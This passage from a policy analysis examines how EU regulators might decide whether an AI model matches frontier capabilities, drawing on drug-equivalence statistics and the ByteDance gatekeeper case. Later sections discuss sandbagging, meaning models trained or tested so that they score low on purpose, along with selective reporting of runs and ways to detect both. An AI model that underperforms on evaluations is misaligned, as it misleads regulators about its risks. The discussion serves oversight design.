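The weakest member of the group fits the Act's wording better, since a model that equals any one of the most advanced models has arguably matched them. But somebody has to decide where the group ends, as with the threshold that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose, and there may be no obvious break. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) shows one ranking from September in which closed models took the first four places and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, took the next four. The best open-weight model was only three points behind the leader.

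A regulator could also compare the candidate with the average and spread of the whole group, much as EFSA does with commercial crop varieties. The result would then not depend on comparison with any single model. But the frontier has so few models that adding one can change the spread a great deal.

The regulator would need to list exact versions and settings, whichever option it chose. Mozilla notes that two of the leading entries in its ranking are deployed systems with fallbacks, so their scores may not come from a single model.

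### Recorded by whom, and when

The Act compares a candidate with capabilities "recorded" in the most advanced models, but doesn't define the word. It could mean scores that companies have published, or only results that a regulator has measured itself. Published scores come from different test set-ups, so the regulator's own results would be easier to compare. The word might also cover withdrawn models, because their results stay on record.

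It is harder to decide whether unreleased models should count as reference models. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, which the European Commission quotes in its guidelines, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Under a literal reading, a model that a company uses only for its own research can't be one of the most advanced general-purpose AI models, however capable it is. Excluding such models is also practical, because outsiders usually can't test them or even know that they exist.

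Counting secret models could also leave the stricter class empty. If a company had an internal model that scored 88, a line 3 points below the best model would be at 85, above all three public leaders, so no model on the market would match the frontier. Leaving secret models out therefore seems better, although companies could then influence the line by timing their releases. The release date can also be unclear. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners on 30 September 2026 and to the public on 13 October. The guidelines treat supply for commercial use in the EU as placing a model on the market, even if it is free, so the earlier date might count if any of those partners were in the EU.

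The Commission assesses whether a model is among the most advanced at the time of notification. Because notification can come before training ends, this may mean comparing a forecast of the finished candidate with today's frontier. Suppose the frontier gains a point a month and training has six months to run. A candidate expected to score 75 would be compared with today's best score of 80, although the best score would be 86 by the time the candidate is released. This makes a finding of parity more likely, and the finding may be out of date when the model reaches users.

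### How standards drift

Equivalence doesn't carry reliably through a chain of comparisons. Anderson and Hauck (1996), in *The transitivity of bioequivalence testing*, examined a series of medicines in which B is bioequivalent to A, C to B, and so on, under the usual limits of 80 to 125 per cent. Such chains are common because a company refines its formulation during development and generic manufacturers then copy the version on sale. When the true differences were small or absent, C and D could fairly safely be assumed to be bioequivalent to A. After six steps, that assumption was no longer safe for the last product.

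They also found that the chain became less reliable as the individual studies became more powerful, because a small study tends to pass only products that look nearly identical, while a large one can also pass a product that truly delivers 10 per cent less. If each copy delivers 90 per cent as much as the one before, the second delivers 81 per cent of the original amount, which is just within the limits. The third delivers 73 per cent and the sixth 53 per cent.

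The same thing can happen in non-inferiority trials, which randomise patients directly between a new treatment and the standard one (Fleming, 2007). Suppose the standard drug cures 80 per cent of patients and the margin is 10 percentage points. A new drug that cures 75 per cent can pass in a large enough trial and become the standard for the next one. A second new drug that cures 70 per cent can then pass, followed by a third that cures 65 per cent. Each new drug is within the margin of the one it was tested against, but the third is 15 points worse than the original standard. Statisticians call this gradual decline "biocreep".

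The standard in a parity test would creep down in this way if every model that matched the weakest reference became a reference itself. With the weakest reference at 76 and a margin of 3 points, a model scoring 74 would match and join the group. Models scoring 72 and 70 could follow, and then last year's best model, at 68. The metal hip's chain of predicates grew by similar small steps. Biocreep in medicine harms patients, whereas here it would mainly burden the providers of mediocre models and fill the stricter class with models that nobody considers advanced.

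The simplest remedy is to keep one list of models that have the extra duties and another of reference models. A model that matches the frontier within the margin would take on the duties, but it would become a reference only if its own score put it among the leaders.

### A match that expires

The original of a generic medicine hardly changes, so a generic that matched it ten years ago should still match it today if both companies have kept their processes under control. A finding that an AI model matches the frontier goes out of date much faster, because the frontier improves while the model stays the same. Hobbhahn and colleagues accept that some models would no longer count as having high-impact capabilities when the regulator raises the threshold in one of their six-monthly updates.

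This follows from the Act's definition. Under the guidelines, the provider of a model that the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new and detailed reasons. A large rise in the frontier might be one such reason.

But a model doesn't become less capable when its rivals improve. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports a controlled test of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes had reached users. It succeeded against six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 per version. On cybersecurity tests, it performed roughly as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. Letting duties lapse as soon as a model fell behind would therefore release some providers while their models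 could still do serious harm. A regulator could reduce this problem by using a narrow margin for entering the class and a wider one for leaving it, though the Act doesn't provide for separate margins.

A finding that a model falls short is more durable, because a rising frontier only widens the gap, but a change in the model can overturn it. The Commission treats later training by the same provider as part of the same model's lifecycle, and a provider whose arguments it has accepted must notify it again if the relevant facts change substantially.

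### A share of a known gap

The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) sets out a well-developed method for deriving a margin from past results. It covers trials that compare a new drug with an established one because giving some patients a placebo would be unethical. The largest possible margin, M1, is the whole effect of the established drug compared with a placebo, estimated from earlier trials. If the established drug cures 30 percentage points more patients than a placebo, M1 is 30 points. A trial that rules out a loss of 30 points or more relative to the established drug shows that the new drug has at least some effect.

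Patients would gain little from a drug that barely works, so the FDA usually expects a smaller margin, M2. This is the part of M1 that a new drug may lose. If doctors want the new drug to keep at least half of the established drug's benefit, M2 is 15 points. The FDA leaves the fraction that must be kept to clinical judgement.

In a parity test, last year's best model could replace the placebo. The frontier has risen from 68 to 80, so M1 is 12 points. If the candidate has to keep half of that gain, M2 is 6 points and the threshold is 74, so a candidate that scores 75 matches the frontier.

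AI testers would have one advantage over drug companies. A trial without a placebo group can't measure M1, so researchers have to assume that the established drug works as well as it did in earlier trials. If its true effect this time is below the margin, they may approve a drug that does nothing. AI testers can give last year's best model the same questions as the other models and measure the gap between it and this year's best. This would also show whether the test is worth using, because a benchmark on which last year's best model scores 79 and this year's scores 80 can hardly show that a candidate has kept up with the frontier.

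The fraction is the weak point. EFSPI, a European federation of statisticians in the pharmaceutical industry, objected to M2 in its comments on the FDA's 2010 draft guidance. It said the choice of fraction was subjective and probably not well understood in many cases, and that M1 should be enough. Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reports that the final version did not redefine M2.

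The FDA's method also has a different purpose from the AI Act's. It is meant to show that a new drug works, and the agency warns that a drug can pass without being nearly as effective as the one it was compared with. A draft EMA guideline treats showing efficacy over an assumed placebo and showing non-inferior efficacy to an active drug as separate aims. The AI Act requires something like the second. Half of a year's progress is an understandable margin for that aim, but the FDA's guidance gives no reason to prefer half to three quarters, which would put the line at 77.

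### The spread among the leaders

If experts agree that models scoring 80, 78 and 76 are all among the most advanced, a 4-point difference evidently doesn't exclude a model from the group. The margin below the best model could then be 4 points. The minimum score would be 76, the same as the weakest reference model's, and the candidate, at 75, would fall one point short.

Applying the crop regulators' calculation to the same scores gives a very different line. The mean is 78 and the standard deviation is 2, so the 95 per cent range for a fourth leading model is

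78 ± 4.30 × 2 × √(1 + 1/3)

or about 68 to 88. The range is so wide because there are only three models. Last year's best model would come within a tenth of a point of matching this year's frontier.

More references would help, but the method can also make the test easier to pass when the frontier advances. The October scores of Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index were 169, 169, 168, 166 and 166, which gives a lower limit of 163. Adding Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 raises the average by a point but roughly doubles the standard deviation, so the limit falls to about 160.5. Setting the limit at the weakest reference's score avoids this problem, although the limit still depends on which models are in the group.

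### Variation between repeated runs

If the standard deviation between complete runs of a test is 1 point, two runs of the same model will differ by more than 2.8 points (1.96 × √2 × 1) about one time in 20. It would be unreasonable to treat a 2-point gap between single runs of two models as evidence of a shortfall, because two runs of the same model can differ by that much.

This is a poor basis for a margin because testers can make the variation as small as they like by averaging more runs. Averaging three runs, as Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend for most of their benchmarks, would reduce the 2.8 points to 1.6, and 100 runs would reduce them to less than 0.3. The margin would then depend on the testing budget. Run-to-run variation is more useful as a check on a margin chosen for other reasons. If the margin is no larger than the variation, the test needs more runs.

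### A time lag behind the frontier

A margin in months is easier to understand than one in index points, and officials already measure the gap between models in months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the cyber capabilities of leading models since 2023. According to The Decoder, AISI found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed frontier in 2026, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI publishes this as information, but a regulator could set a margin in months by deciding that a model matches the frontier if it equals the best model of, say, three months ago.

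*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) shows how such a rule might work. For each open-weight model, Raschka measured the lag since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. When the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the lag was 64 days. By 3 December it was 93 days, although neither Kimi nor the closed model had changed. Under a 90-day rule, Kimi would have matched the frontier on release but stopped matching it at the end of November. Amazon's Ergo would never have matched it, because it was already 175 days behind when its weights were released.

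The lag also depends on the tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. The same models could therefore pass a six-month rule on public benchmarks and fail it on private ones. The lag is different again in cybersecurity, where Mantell and Stewart put GLM-5.3 at 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They caution that some scores come from only a few tests.

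A lag in months does not convert to a fixed number of points. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. But according to Epoch AI's trend, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, four months are worth less than 5 points, and 8 points take almost seven months. Both figures can be right, because the frontier advances in jumps and its recent jumps have been large. A provider 6 points behind would be within a margin of 8 points but outside a margin of four months converted at the trend rate.

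The uncertainty in each score adds to the problem. Epoch AI estimated GPT-5.5 at 158.2, with an interval from 155.4 to 165.8. The width of that interval is about what the frontier gains in nine months. Some of this error probably cancels when two models are tested on the same benchmarks, but the data are not precise enough to state a lag to the day.

In the invented case, the frontier has risen by 12 points in a year. If the rise was steady, the best score was 77 three months ago and 74 six months ago, so the candidate fails a three-month rule and passes a six-month one. If the whole rise came from one release two months ago, both thresholds would be 68 and the candidate would easily pass both rules. If that release came seven months ago, both thresholds would be 80 and it would fail both.

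### The difference at which risk changes

The best-justified margin would be the largest shortfall that leaves systemic risk about the same. The Act created the stricter class because of that risk, so a shortfall that doesn't affect it shouldn't affect a model's classification.

Benchmark points are a poor guide to this. Suppose a harmful project takes ten steps, all of which must succeed, and a model's score is its chance of completing any one step. A model with a score of 80 per cent completes the project 11 per cent of the time (0.80 to the power of ten), and one with 75 per cent completes it 6 per cent of the time. The 5-point gap roughly halves the chance of success. If the model could detect failed steps and retry them, the gap might hardly matter. Only practical trials could show which of these cases is closer to reality.

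A threshold based on risk also fits poorly with a test of parity. If trials showed that any model scoring above 70 gives an amateur substantial help with a dangerous task, the natural threshold would be 70, regardless of where the frontier was. In Lee's Firefox experiment, GLM-5.3 was likewise dangerous without being at the frontier. Yet the Commission's guidelines reject a fixed level of capability, and a threshold that stayed at 70 would eventually include nearly every new model. The Commission could still use evidence about risk to set the width of the margin below the current frontier. For models that are dangerous however far below the frontier they are, it would probably have to rely on designation based on impact.

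### One candidate and four lines

The candidate's score is the same in every row below, and each rule has a respectable argument behind it.

| Rule | Line | Candidate at 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the past year's gain | 74 | Match |
| Weakest reference model | 76 | No match |
| Best model of three months ago | 77 | No match |
| Best model of six months ago | 74 | Match |

A provider that saw these results first would presumably favor the weakest reference model, while an official who wanted to include the candidate would prefer one of the other two lines at 74. This makes the case for choosing the rule in advance stronger than the case for any particular rule.

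Sampling error makes the case even harder to decide. With 2,000 shared questions and about as much disagreement between the models as in the earlier example, the 90 per cent interval for the gap between the candidate and the best model runs from about −6.5 to −3.5 points. If the lines are treated as fixed margins of 6, 4 and 3 points below the best score, the candidate clearly falls short only under the three-month rule, and the other three results are inconclusive. To settle them, the regulator would need at least 4,300 questions, even if the observed gap stayed at exactly 5 points.

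### A fixed number or a judgement in each case

A margin fixed in advance lets a provider test its own model and predict the result. It also means that two providers with the same gap get the same result, and that nobody can change the margin after seeing the scores.

A fixed margin gives providers only limited certainty, because a provider planning a model in spring may know that the margin is 5 points but not which model it will have to match in autumn. Only a fixed pass mark would remove that doubt, and the Commission has ruled one out. A fixed margin also doesn't guarantee equal treatment, since two identical models notified a month apart could get different results if a rival releases a new model in between. A regulator could freeze its list of reference models for six months, but it would then be using an outdated frontier towards the end of each period.

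Margins fixed in advance can also jump when a cure rate changes slightly. In the 1990s, most antibiotic trials submitted to the FDA used a set scale of margins. If the better drug cured between 70 and 79 per cent of patients, the other could fall short by up to 20 points; in the next band up, the limit was 15. A rise in the better drug's cure rate from 79 to 80 per cent raised the minimum for the other drug from 59 to 65 per cent. In 1997, European regulators proposed a 10-point margin throughout, possibly smaller where cure rates were very high. A company could calculate either margin before its trial, but the same drug could pass with one regulator and fail with the other.

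The first argument for using judgement is that the field moves quickly. The Commission's guidelines say that a case-by-case assessment will always be necessary. Such an assessment clearly helps when the standard test doesn't suit a model. In the example from Hobbhahn and colleagues, a competent official would have responded to DeepSeek-R1's faulty result by asking for a retest.

But that official would be judging whether the test was valid, which doesn't require discretion over the margin. Without a margin, a verdict can be accurate and still leave unclear whether a model matches the frontier. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, concluded that GLM-5.2 was "significantly less capable" in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models. AISI's estimate of four to seven months was for the same model. Two officials could accept both findings and still disagree about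 whether GLM-5.2 matched the frontier, and its provider couldn't tell from either finding how much the model would have to improve to count as a match.

The FDA's non-inferiority trials combine the two approaches. Clinical judgement determines M2, and the company has to specify it before the trial. An AI regulator could likewise publish a dated list of references and a rule for the margin, review both every six months, and keep its discretion for models that the standard test measures badly. A share of the past year's gain looks the most workable of the five kinds of margin at present, because testers can measure it with the same questions and it rises with the frontier. Setting the share at a half is a policy decision, and better evidence about risk could justify a different share.

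## Who must prove what, and what happens when the result is unclear

The maker of a generic medicine or a new device must prove that its product is equivalent to an existing one and can't sell the product if the result is inconclusive. The maker therefore has good reason to pay for careful tests, and regulators can leave most of the testing to the maker.

Unlike a maker of generic medicines, the provider of an AI model gains when a test finds a difference, because it has fewer duties if its model falls short of the frontier. If a regulator copied the medicines rule and treated every model as different until somebody proved a match, an inconclusive test would benefit the provider. The provider could get an inconclusive result by using few questions or a noisy set-up. It might also be tempted to sandbag, which means making the model score low on purpose. EU law avoids part of this problem by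 requiring some providers, depending on their models' training compute, to prove that their models do not match the frontier.

### Above the compute threshold

Once a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, its provider has to overcome the presumption that it has high-impact capabilities. Article 52(2) of the AI Act lets the provider submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" with its notification. The provider must demonstrate that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks. Paragraphs 33 to 42 of the European Commission's guidelines explain how the Commission will treat such arguments.

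A provider can argue that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones and therefore can't present systemic risk, which the Act ties to high-impact capabilities. Or it can accept that the model is highly capable but argue that it presents no systemic risk. The guidelines give no example of a successful argument of this second kind. They exclude the most obvious one, that safeguards the provider has built or plans to build remove the risk, because the Commission considers that the risk remains and needs continuous management.

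If safeguards can't take a model out of the stricter class, the regulator would need to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse questions. Otherwise, safeguards could take the model out of the class indirectly by lowering its score. For example, a model that could solve 80 per cent of a set of biology questions would score only 72 per cent if its safeguards made it refuse one question in ten, whether or not it could solve it.

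When a provider argues that its model is less capable, the Commission strongly advises it to describe, alongside its benchmark results, anything else that affects capability. This includes the model's design, size, training data and methods, the tools it will use and how much text it can handle at once. Officials could use these details to judge whether a low score is plausible. They would have reason to recheck a poor result from a model with good data, a conventional design and five times the threshold compute.

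Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its comments and give it access to the file. The guidelines set no deadline for the decision, but the provider's extra duties continue in the meantime, so filing a weak case does not delay them. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision. The Commission can reverse its decision if the facts change substantially or if the provider's information turns out to be seriously incomplete or misleading.

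### Below the compute threshold

For a model below the threshold, the Commission has to justify designation, and the extra duties begin only when it informs the provider. The guidelines don't specify how strong the Commission's evidence must be.

A provider that asks for a reassessment after six months must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation, so it can't repeat an argument that failed. If the Commission upholds the designation, the provider can ask again after another six months. The guidelines describe this right only for models the Commission has designated in this way, not for models whose providers failed to rebut the compute presumption.

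If a provider should have notified the Commission and didn't, the Commission can designate its model and fine the provider. The provider's duties then apply retroactively from the moment the model met the legal condition.

The Commission also must get most of its evidence from the company it wants to designate. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

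### The same wording in the Digital Markets Act

In paragraph 37 of the guidelines, the Commission asks whether a provider's arguments are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. Article 52(2) doesn't contain the word "manifestly", but Article 3(5) of the Digital Markets Act (DMA) does. The DMA is a 2022 EU law that imposes special duties on "gatekeepers", the large online platforms through which many businesses reach their customers. The guidelines also put the burden of proof on the provider, in a sentence that repeats a DMA recital almost word for word. EU judges have already interpreted the DMA's wording, which gives AI providers some idea of what to expect.

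The DMA presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets certain thresholds. Its EU turnover must have been at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or its market value at least €75 billion in the last year. It must offer the same service in at least three member states, and the service must have had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU in each of the last three years. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, met the thresholds, with 125 million users in 2022, but argued that it wasn't a gatekeeper. The Commission rejected its arguments in September 2023, nine weeks after ByteDance had notified it, and the company went to court.

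In *ByteDance v Commission*, the General Court (2024), the lower of the EU's two main courts, dismissed ByteDance's case and rejected its argument that it only needed to raise doubts about the presumption. The judges inferred a higher standard from the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" in Article 3(5). A company's arguments must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is open to question, though they don't have to disprove it conclusively. A company may also use arguments it can't quantify, as long as they relate directly to the thresholds.

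ByteDance argued that its market value came mostly from China and so was weak evidence of its importance in Europe. An AI provider could similarly argue that it wasted much of its compute, so the total is weak evidence of what the model can do. The judges accepted the Commission's view that ByteDance's high value, together with TikTok's many European users, reflected its financial capacity and its potential to earn money from those users. The AI provider's argument would likewise be harder to make at 10^26 FLOP than at 1.1 × 10^25, because the Commission considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold.

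ByteDance also described itself as a challenger to bigger companies. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *Digital Markets Act* (2024), reports the judges' answer that TikTok had quickly reached half the size of Facebook and Instagram. That was enough because the DMA doesn't require a gatekeeper to be as large as the largest platforms. The AI Act does require a model to match the most advanced ones, so an AI provider would have a much better argument than ByteDance had if it could show that its model was only half as good.

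ByteDance has appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, which held a hearing on 12 May 2026. The case is the first challenge to a gatekeeper designation to reach that court (Reuters, *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court*, 2026). ByteDance argued that it had to call its gatekeeper status into question, but not prove it wrong (Crofts, *ByteDance argues EU court wrongly assessed its rebuttal of tech gatekeeper status*, 2026).

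Advocate General Biondi, who advises the judges, proposed on 15 October that they dismiss ByteDance's appeal. His opinion, which Schrepel (2026) analyses in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, covers only some of ByteDance's points and doesn't bind the Court. Biondi would keep the General Court's standard, which he says requires arguments that are "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". The Court appears not to have ruled yet.

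Its ruling will matter for AI providers because they have little other guidance. Schrepel searched 1,061 EU judgments and found the phrase "high degree of plausibility" only in the one under appeal. But the two laws differ in several ways, some of which an AI provider could use.

Under the DMA, arguments that manifestly call the presumption into question lead to a market investigation, which Biondi thinks the Commission must open. The guidelines on the AI Act describe no such stage and apply the same standard to the final decision. A provider that meets it would presumably leave the class without having proved a shortfall outright.

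The AI Act also provides a weaker basis for a high standard. Biondi called the General Court's use of the word "exceptionally" unfortunate. If the Court of Justice agrees, a high standard would probably have to rest on the word "manifestly", which the Commission added to the AI rules through guidelines that don't bind providers.

The timing of notification could disadvantage providers. In Biondi's view, the DMA requires a company to submit all its evidence with its notification. Article 52(2) of the AI Act also refers to arguments presented "with its notification". An AI provider may have to notify before training ends, so under a strict reading it could submit only forecasts and couldn't add the finished model's results later.

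### Three models under two rules

An example with invented figures shows the effect of the burden of proof. A regulator has set a margin of 5 points and has a 90 per cent interval for each of three candidates, measured against the same reference. No law prescribes this test.

| Candidate | Interval, candidate minus reference | Result | If the provider must disprove parity | If the Commission must prove parity |
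|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 to +1 | Shown to match | In the class | In the class |
| B | −9 to −1 | Inconclusive | In the class | Outside |
| C | −14 to −7 | Shown to fall short | Outside | Outside |

The burden of proof changes the outcome only for B. Its estimated shortfall is 5 points, exactly the margin, so the data favour neither side.

If the provider must disprove parity, the test starts from the hypothesis that the candidate matches the reference, and the provider has to show that the whole interval lies below −5. A model that matches the frontier then has at most a 5 per cent chance of leaving the class, but the test does not limit the chance that a weaker model stays in.

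If the Commission must prove parity, the test assumes that the candidate falls short unless the whole interval is above −5. A model that does fall short then has at most a 5 per cent chance of entering the class, but one that matches the frontier may escape much more often.

Under the AI Act, B's classification could depend on its training compute. If its developer used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the presumption applies and the inconclusive result probably leaves B in the class. If the developer used 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the Commission would have to justify designating B, and the same result would provide little support for doing so.

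The legal standard doesn't correspond exactly to a 5 per cent error rate. B's provider would probably succeed under the standard that ByteDance wanted, because the result certainly raises doubts about parity, but it would probably fail under the General Court's standard. A result of −10 to −4 would be harder to judge. Its estimate is −7, and if the true gap were exactly 5 points, an estimate that low or lower would occur about 14 per cent of the time. Under the usual statistical rule this is inconclusive, but a judge might find a real shortfall highly plausible. The Commission could prevent the dispute by publishing the error rate it will accept.

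### Who gains from a small test

The two rules also give a provider opposite incentives about the quality of a test. In the next table, the reference and one candidate would each solve 80 per cent of all possible questions, and a second candidate would solve 70 per cent. The models answer separate sets of questions, and the margin is again 5 points.

| Questions for each model | Equal model escapes if the Commission must prove parity | Weaker model stays in if the provider must disprove parity |
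|---|---|---|
| 50 | 85 per cent | 86 per cent |
| 200 | 65 per cent | 69 per cent |
| 2,000 | 1 per cent | 2 per cent |

A test with only 50 questions benefits the provider of a model at the frontier when the Commission has the burden of proof. If the provider has the burden instead, a small test mostly harms providers of weaker models, who can improve their chances by paying for a larger test. Makers of generic drugs have the same incentive to run larger tests, and creating this incentive is the main reason to put the burden on the provider wherever the law allows.

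A provider can also gain from running a small test many times. If a model's true score is 78 per cent, the lowest of 20 scores on fresh sets of 200 questions will typically be about 5 points below that. The provider could submit that score and leave out the other 19. Makers of generic drugs could similarly leave out failed studies until the FDA began to require them. An AI regulator could make providers register each test before running it and submit every result.

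### Could the test have found a difference?

A weak test lacks what medicines regulators call assay sensitivity. ICH's guideline E10, on the choice of control groups in clinical trials, defines this as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from one that is less effective or doesn't work.

Regulators worry about trials that cannot detect a drug's effect. Trials of antidepressants known to work often show no advantage over a placebo, for example because many patients recover on their own or skip doses. If such a trial compares a new antidepressant with an established one and finds no difference, either both drugs worked or neither had a visible effect. Researchers can find out which by giving a third group a placebo, where that is ethical. If the established drug clearly beats the placebo, the trial was able to detect an effect. Without a placebo group, researchers have to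 show that similar trials reliably detected the established drug's effect in the past and that they ran this one equally well.

In a parity test, last year's best model could again serve as the placebo. Suppose the reference and last year's best model scored 80 and 68 per cent in earlier tests. If they now score 79 and 67 on the questions given to the candidate, the test can evidently detect a 12-point gap. If they score 55 and 45, something is probably wrong with the grading or the set-up, and the regulator should fix it before judging the candidate.

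The known models should resemble the candidate. In the trial by Hobbhahn and colleagues, the text allowance was too short for DeepSeek-R1. A check on GPT-4o would not have revealed this, because GPT-4o doesn't reason at such length, but a check on another long-reasoning model with a known score might have.

A minimum sample is another safeguard, and it matters most when the Commission has the burden of proof but relies on the provider's tests. The regulator could require enough questions that a model exactly as good as the reference would have an 80 per cent chance of being shown to match it. With a 5-point margin, that takes about 790 questions per model if each model gets a different set. The regulator could instead set a maximum width for the interval, which would let providers use fewer questions if they gave both models the same ones.

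The regulator should also repeat some tests itself. Suppose a provider reports a score of 70 per cent on 2,000 questions, and the regulator gets 78 per cent on 500 fresh questions of equal difficulty. The standard error of the difference is 2.1 points, so a gap of 8 points is very unlikely to be chance. Hobbhahn and colleagues would let the regulator's result prevail if it was obtained with the same methods and is substantially better. The word "substantially" is necessary because, if the regulator always took the higher of two equally precise scores, luck alone would raise a model's score by about 1.6 points on average in a test of 200 questions. The researchers don't define the word, but the regulator could apply it to any difference larger than chance would normally produce, which is about 3.5 points in this example.

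### Low scores on purpose

A minimum sample does not protect against sandbagging. Suppose a model can solve 80 per cent of the questions, as many as the reference, but deliberately fails one in eight of those and scores 70 per cent. With 2,000 separate questions for each model, it would clearly appear to fall short, whichever side has the burden of proof. A larger test would only make the false result look more certain. Testing known models alongside it wouldn't reveal the problem either, because their scores would be normal.

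Careless testing usually hides a difference, whereas sandbagging creates one where none exists.

Hobbhahn and colleagues distinguish two cases. A developer may train its model to do badly, either on everything or on one selected benchmark. Or it may leave the model unchanged but test it in a way that fails to bring out its abilities, for instance by giving it poor tools.

Training a model to fail one benchmark could be very effective under their own formula. Qwen2.5-72B passed their example threshold, but only about eight more wrong answers on GPQA-diamond, the benchmark with the largest weight, would have put it below the threshold, with no loss of ability elsewhere.

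The researchers propose to ban training on the test questions, whether to raise or to lower the score, and to enforce the ban through statistical analysis and whistleblower reports. Statistical analysis can catch crude violations. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, so a model that guesses gets about 10 per cent right. A model that scores 4 per cent on 1,000 questions must recognise some of the right answers in order to avoid them. A developer who aimed for a believable score, such as 70 per cent, would not produce this evidence.

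Hidden test questions are more promising. A model that has learned to fail particular public questions should do better on new ones of the same difficulty, so a large gap between its two scores would be suspicious. The regulator would also have to test the reference model on the hidden questions, in case they are easier. The researchers suggest the regulator could offer hidden benchmarks through an online interface, so developers can run them without obtaining the questions. This check would miss a model that has learned to do badly at a whole subject, or that can recognise testing.

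The researchers would specify the test procedure in detail to stop developers from testing their models badly. They specify the type of prompt, the randomness setting and the number of runs for the question-and-answer benchmarks, which leaves little room for manipulation. They concede that it's easier to hold back a model that works with tools, because its performance depends on the software around it. They would require at least a command line, a way to run Python programs and a tool for making precise edits to code. That should be enough for a rough comparison, but a developer could still choose weak versions of all three.

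They also expect reputation to deter providers, because customers would see a low score as a sign of a weak product. This works best for abilities that customers pay for. A provider that advertised excellent programming results and submitted poor ones to the Commission would contradict itself in public. But few customers choose a model for its knowledge of dangerous viruses, so a provider could accept a low score in that field with almost no harm to its reputation. Repeat tests by the regulator would be most valuable for abilities like this, which matter to few customers.

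### The cost for small providers

Putting the burden on providers could be unfair to small ones, which have fewer staff and less experience with formal testing. Running the benchmarks is unlikely to be the main expense. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest treating a benchmark as too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 to run or takes one skilled person more than three days. Their full set of six benchmarks would then require at most $6,000 and 18 days of work. A company that has spent tens of millions of euros on training can afford that. Under the researchers' three-step procedure, providers of clearly weaker models would avoid most of this testing, and the regulator could supply ready-made test software in an open-source framework such as Inspect.

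Proving a small shortfall takes many more questions than proving a large one. If a model truly trails by 10 points, a test needs about 910 separate questions to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that it falls short by more than 5. If the model trails by 6 points, the test needs almost 22,000. Some models just below the line will therefore stay in the class because their providers can't prove the shortfall. These models are nearly as capable as those that belong there, so the mistake seems tolerable.

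The duties probably cost more than the tests. A small company whose training was inefficient could exceed 10^25 FLOP with a mediocre model, and would have to evaluate and secure it as a frontier model until the Commission decided its case. A deadline for that decision would address this problem better than shifting the burden of proof. The regulator could also decide obvious cases quickly, since no precise test is needed when a model trails the frontier by 20 points.

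### Models designed to fall short

A provider could also aim for a model just weak enough to stay out of the class. If the provider has the burden of proof, aiming slightly below the line doesn't work. With 2,000 shared questions and about as much disagreement between the models as in the earlier examples, its model would have to trail by around 7.2 points to have an 80 per cent chance of being shown to fall short. If the Commission has the burden, under the same conditions, a model that trails by only 4 points would stay out of the class 70 per cent of the time, even though it matches the frontier within the margin.

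If a provider avoids the duties by making its model really less capable, the public may lose nothing, because the risk is presumably lower too. The concern is a weakness that somebody can easily undo. A provider that escaped the presumption has to notify the Commission again if it restores the missing ability, at least where the change is substantial. But if anyone can download the model's parameters, other people could do the retraining. A regulator could check for this by giving the model a small amount of extra training on questions like those in the test before testing it. If its score jumps to the level of the frontier, the original low score was a poor guide to what users could get out of the model.

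Developers can also aim just below the compute threshold, where the burden of proof passes to the Commission. This is becoming easier because better training methods produce a more capable model from the same compute each year. The Commission could respond by using its power to add benchmarks and asking EU lawmakers to attach a presumption to them. If a model then came close enough to the frontier on a standard test, its provider would have to show that it falls short, however little compute it had used. The provider of a model like B could no longer avoid this burden by training it with 9 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 1.1 × 10^25.
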